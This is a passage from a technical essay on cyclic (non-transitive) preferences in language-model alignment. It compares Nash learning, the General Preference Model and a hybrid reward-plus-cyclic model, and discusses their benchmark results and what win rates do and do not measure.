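A cycle therefore does not always lead to random answers. In an example by Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the equilibrium puts all its probability on the fourth. A cycle affects the equilibrium only if no response beats every response in the cycle.

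When the equilibrium mixes responses, it must use at least three. If it used only two, one would beat the other by a majority, and the losing response would win less than half of its comparisons with the mixture. The policy would do better without the losing response.

More generally, the responses divide into ranked tiers. Each tier is either a single response or a set linked by a cycle, and every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one. The equilibrium uses only responses from the top tier, though not necessarily all of them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, four responses form a cycle, but the equilibrium uses three of them equally and the fourth not at all.

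They also estimate how often one response beats all the others when the rankings of a panel of labelers follow the Luce model. With n responses, the probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for three labelers and to 1/n for an even number of labelers. They conclude that Nash learning will usually give varied answers and so preserve minority preferences.

But as with Condorcet cycles, these results describe small random panels. In the whole population, the equilibrium is the response with the greatest weight, unless several tie. If people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, Nash learning and reward training end with the same response when the penalty is negligible.

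A single response can also leave out a large minority. In our earlier example with 100 labelers, the equilibrium without a penalty is to choose a every time, although 49 labelers rank it last.

### Vectors in place of scores

A preference model that reads two responses together has to process every pair. Comparing a hundred responses this way takes 4,950 evaluations, or 9,900 if the model reads each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position. The General Preference Model, introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by reading each response once, together with the prompt, and representing it as a short list of numbers, or vector.

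In the simplest version, each vector has two numbers. If x has the vector (x₁, x₂) and y has (y₁, y₂), then the preference score is

s(x, y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁.

The probability that x wins is the logistic function of this score. The score is skew-symmetric, meaning that exchanging x and y reverses its sign, so the order of presentation can't affect the prediction. For longer vectors, the model sums one such term for each successive pair of numbers, with weights that depend on the prompt.

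These vectors represent our cycle:

| Answer | Vector |
|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) |
| b | (0, 0.41) |
| c | (−2.09, −1.39) |

For a against b, the score is 1 × 0.41 − 0 × 0 = 0.41, which gives a a 60% chance of winning. For b against c, the score is 0.86, which gives b a 70% chance, and for c against a, it is 1.39, which gives c an 80% chance. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which each response x has the vector (r(x), 1), because the score for x against y is then r(x) − r(y).

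The network processes each response only once, so a hundred responses need a hundred passes. The number of pairwise scores still grows with the square of the number of responses, but each score takes only a few multiplications. This is why Zhang and colleagues describe the model's computation as linear in the number of responses. They also prove that vectors with 2k numbers can represent any pattern of preference scores among k responses. The vectors in their experiments had between two and eight numbers, which is enough to represent some cycles but not every pattern.

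### Do the gains come from cycles?

Zhang and colleagues first tested the model on cycles they built from ratings of language-model responses. In one dataset, honest responses are preferred to truthful ones, truthful to helpful, and helpful to honest. Their model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly on all four datasets, while the Bradley–Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. A single set of scores can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, or about 67%. Because the cycles were constructed, the test shows that the vectors can represent cycles but not that human preferences contain them.

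The existing benchmark RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses to each prompt. With a two-billion-parameter base model, the General Preference Model averaged 82.3% and Bradley–Terry averaged 74.9%. With eight billion parameters, the figures were 91.9% and 90.6%. One comparison per prompt cannot form a cycle, so these gains must come from some other difference in how the models learn.

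The team then used both kinds of preference model to train a language model, Llama 3 8B, with two methods. SPPO uses win rates, and GPO uses the average preference score. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with its own. The table gives the results after three rounds of training, with the General Preference Model first and Bradley–Terry second in each cell.

| Preference model size and training method | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length in tokens |
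|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SPPO | 45.6% / 42.1% | 36.1% / 40.0% | 2,498 / 2,136 |
| 2 billion, GPO | 48.3% / 44.2% | 37.7% / 42.2% | 2,582 / 2,151 |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 41.6% / 40.9% | 39.5% / 42.6% | 2,385 / 1,948 |
| 8 billion, GPO | 41.5% / 38.6% | 39.0% / 40.4% | 3,249 / 1,969 |

The General Preference Model had the higher win rate in all four cases, but its answers were also longer, and AI judges tend to favour long answers. After adjustment for length, Bradley–Terry did better in all four. These results give little reason to think that representing cycles improved the answers.

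### A reward plus a cyclic term

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (May 2026) points out that with two numbers per response, the General Preference Model cannot represent a cycle together with another response that beats everything in it.

We can see why by drawing the vectors as arrows from a common point. The formula makes x beat y when the anticlockwise turn from x to y is less than 180°. If one response beats all three members of a cycle, their arrows lie within the half-turn anticlockwise from that response's arrow. But within a half-turn, each arrow beats those that come after it, so the three can't form a cycle. Vectors with more dimensions can represent some such cases, but for any fixed number of dimensions, they fail on some larger cycle.

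This is an important limitation, because a response that beats everything in a cycle is exactly what makes the equilibrium a single response. The paper's solution is to add an ordinary reward:

s(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) + c(x, y),

where c is the score from the General Preference Model. A response with a high enough reward can then beat every member of a cycle, whatever the cyclic term is. The division resembles HodgeRank's, but here a neural network learns both parts and can apply them to new responses.

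The hybrid scored highest on RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four responses. With two billion parameters, it averaged 57.6%, compared with 56.4% for the best General Preference Model and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. With eight billion, it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for both of the others.

These differences are small. The paper emphasises the category with several equally correct answers, where the larger hybrid scored 74.5% and Bradley–Terry 73.5%. All the scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so the difference appears to be a single question. In one configuration of the larger model, removing a constraint on the vectors raised the average from 70.7% to 71.3%, higher than the full method's average in any configuration. As with the first RewardBench, a model could do well by scoring correct answers above incorrect ones, without representing any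 cycles.

The paper reports larger gains from using the hybrid to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the new method won 46.8% of comparisons, compared with 42.1% for training with the General Preference Model and 40.9% with Bradley–Terry. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 44.8%, 1.75 percentage points higher than the hybrid with ordinary training. Unlike the earlier gains in raw win rate, this improvement doesn't depend on longer answers.

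However, the new training method gives the cyclic term less weight than the reward. In round t, it multiplies the reward difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic term therefore has no weight in the first round, and by the third its weight is 0.42, compared with 1.58 for the reward difference. If the method's extra gain came from cycles, we would not expect it to improve when cycles count for less. The gradual schedule and the greater weight on the reward are more likely explanations.

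The learned cyclic term is also not purely cyclic. That would require the vectors to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). The paper acknowledges that the term may therefore contain some ordinary ranking information. A better test would use human comparisons of all three pairs in many sets of three responses, and check whether the hybrid is more accurate specifically on the sets with stable cycles.

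### Is a random answer a good answer?

If a cycle is one person's mistake, randomising among the answers is a poor response. Someone who repeats the comparisons more carefully might withdraw one and end up with a consistent ranking. The equilibrium is computed as if all three comparisons were correct, so it gives some probability to answers that the person would reject on reflection. In our example, at least some of the labelers must either have made this kind of mistake or have genuinely cyclic preferences.

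This objection matters less for questions with a correct answer. If most labelers recognise the correct answer, it beats every alternative, and without a penalty the equilibrium always gives it. The objection is also weaker when a cycle comes from groups with different but consistent rankings. In the Condorcet paradox, the equilibrium gives each group its favourite answer a third of the time, while always giving the same answer would mean two groups never get theirs.

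Even so, the equilibrium is unbeaten only before an answer is drawn. If the policy in our example answers a, 80% of labelers would have preferred c. Mr. S, with his cyclic preferences over three jobs, would have a similar problem. Some lottery over the jobs is at least as good to him as any other, but once he has a job, he will pay to exchange it, and the money pump can begin.

Every answer in the cycle loses to another, so no method can avoid this by choosing a different answer. But if the cycle comes from stable groups, knowing who is asking may help, because a model could then give each group its favourite answer every time. Standard reward models and standard preference models don't receive this information.

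### Winning often and winning by a lot

A win rate measures how often people prefer one response to another, but not how much better they think it is. It can therefore rank policies differently from expected reward, even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. In the earlier example, the worst, middle and best outputs have scores of 0, 1 and 10. A policy that gives the best output 20% of the time and the worst 80% of the time has an expected score of 2, compared with 1 for always giving the middle output. Yet it loses to the middle output in 58% of comparisons, because every win counts the same regardless of the difference in scores.

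Which policy is better depends on whether the scores measure how much people care or only how reliably they notice a difference.

Fishburn's φ need not be a win rate, so it could include strength of preference. Zhang and colleagues move in this direction by training on log odds, which give near-unanimous preferences more weight. Using log odds in our example would change the equilibrium probabilities to 32%, 53% and 15%. But log odds still come from choice frequencies, so they have the same limitation as Bradley–Terry scores. Developers could instead base φ on stated payments.

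### Training and checking without a score

Policies are also harder to train with the new methods. In an October 2026 tutorial, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues say the main drawback of Nash learning is that it requires solving a problem with both a maximum and a minimum. Reward training only has to optimise one policy against a fixed target. Nash learning needs cautious updates to stop the policy from circling, and each update requires comparisons between responses. But Zeng and colleagues argue that it lets developers use preference data from everyone, even when the combined preferences are not transitive.

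A utility function also makes a goal easier to state and inspect. Developers can look at the responses with the highest scores, add a bonus for some property, or add up rewards over several steps. Without scores, they have to specify how each response compares with every other.

Progress is also harder to measure. Suppose a developer replaces a policy whenever a new one beats it. In our example, the developer could replace "always c" with "always b" (which wins 70% of the time), then with "always a" (60%), and then with "always c" again (80%). After three apparent improvements, the developer would be back at the original policy.

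The equilibrium does provide a fixed standard. We can measure any policy by how often the best opposing response beats it. That figure is 80% for always answering a, 60% for b and 70% for c, but only 50% for the equilibrium. This is easy to calculate with three answers, but with a language model the best opposing response could be any text, so a developer who fails to find one that wins more than half the time can't be sure that none exists.
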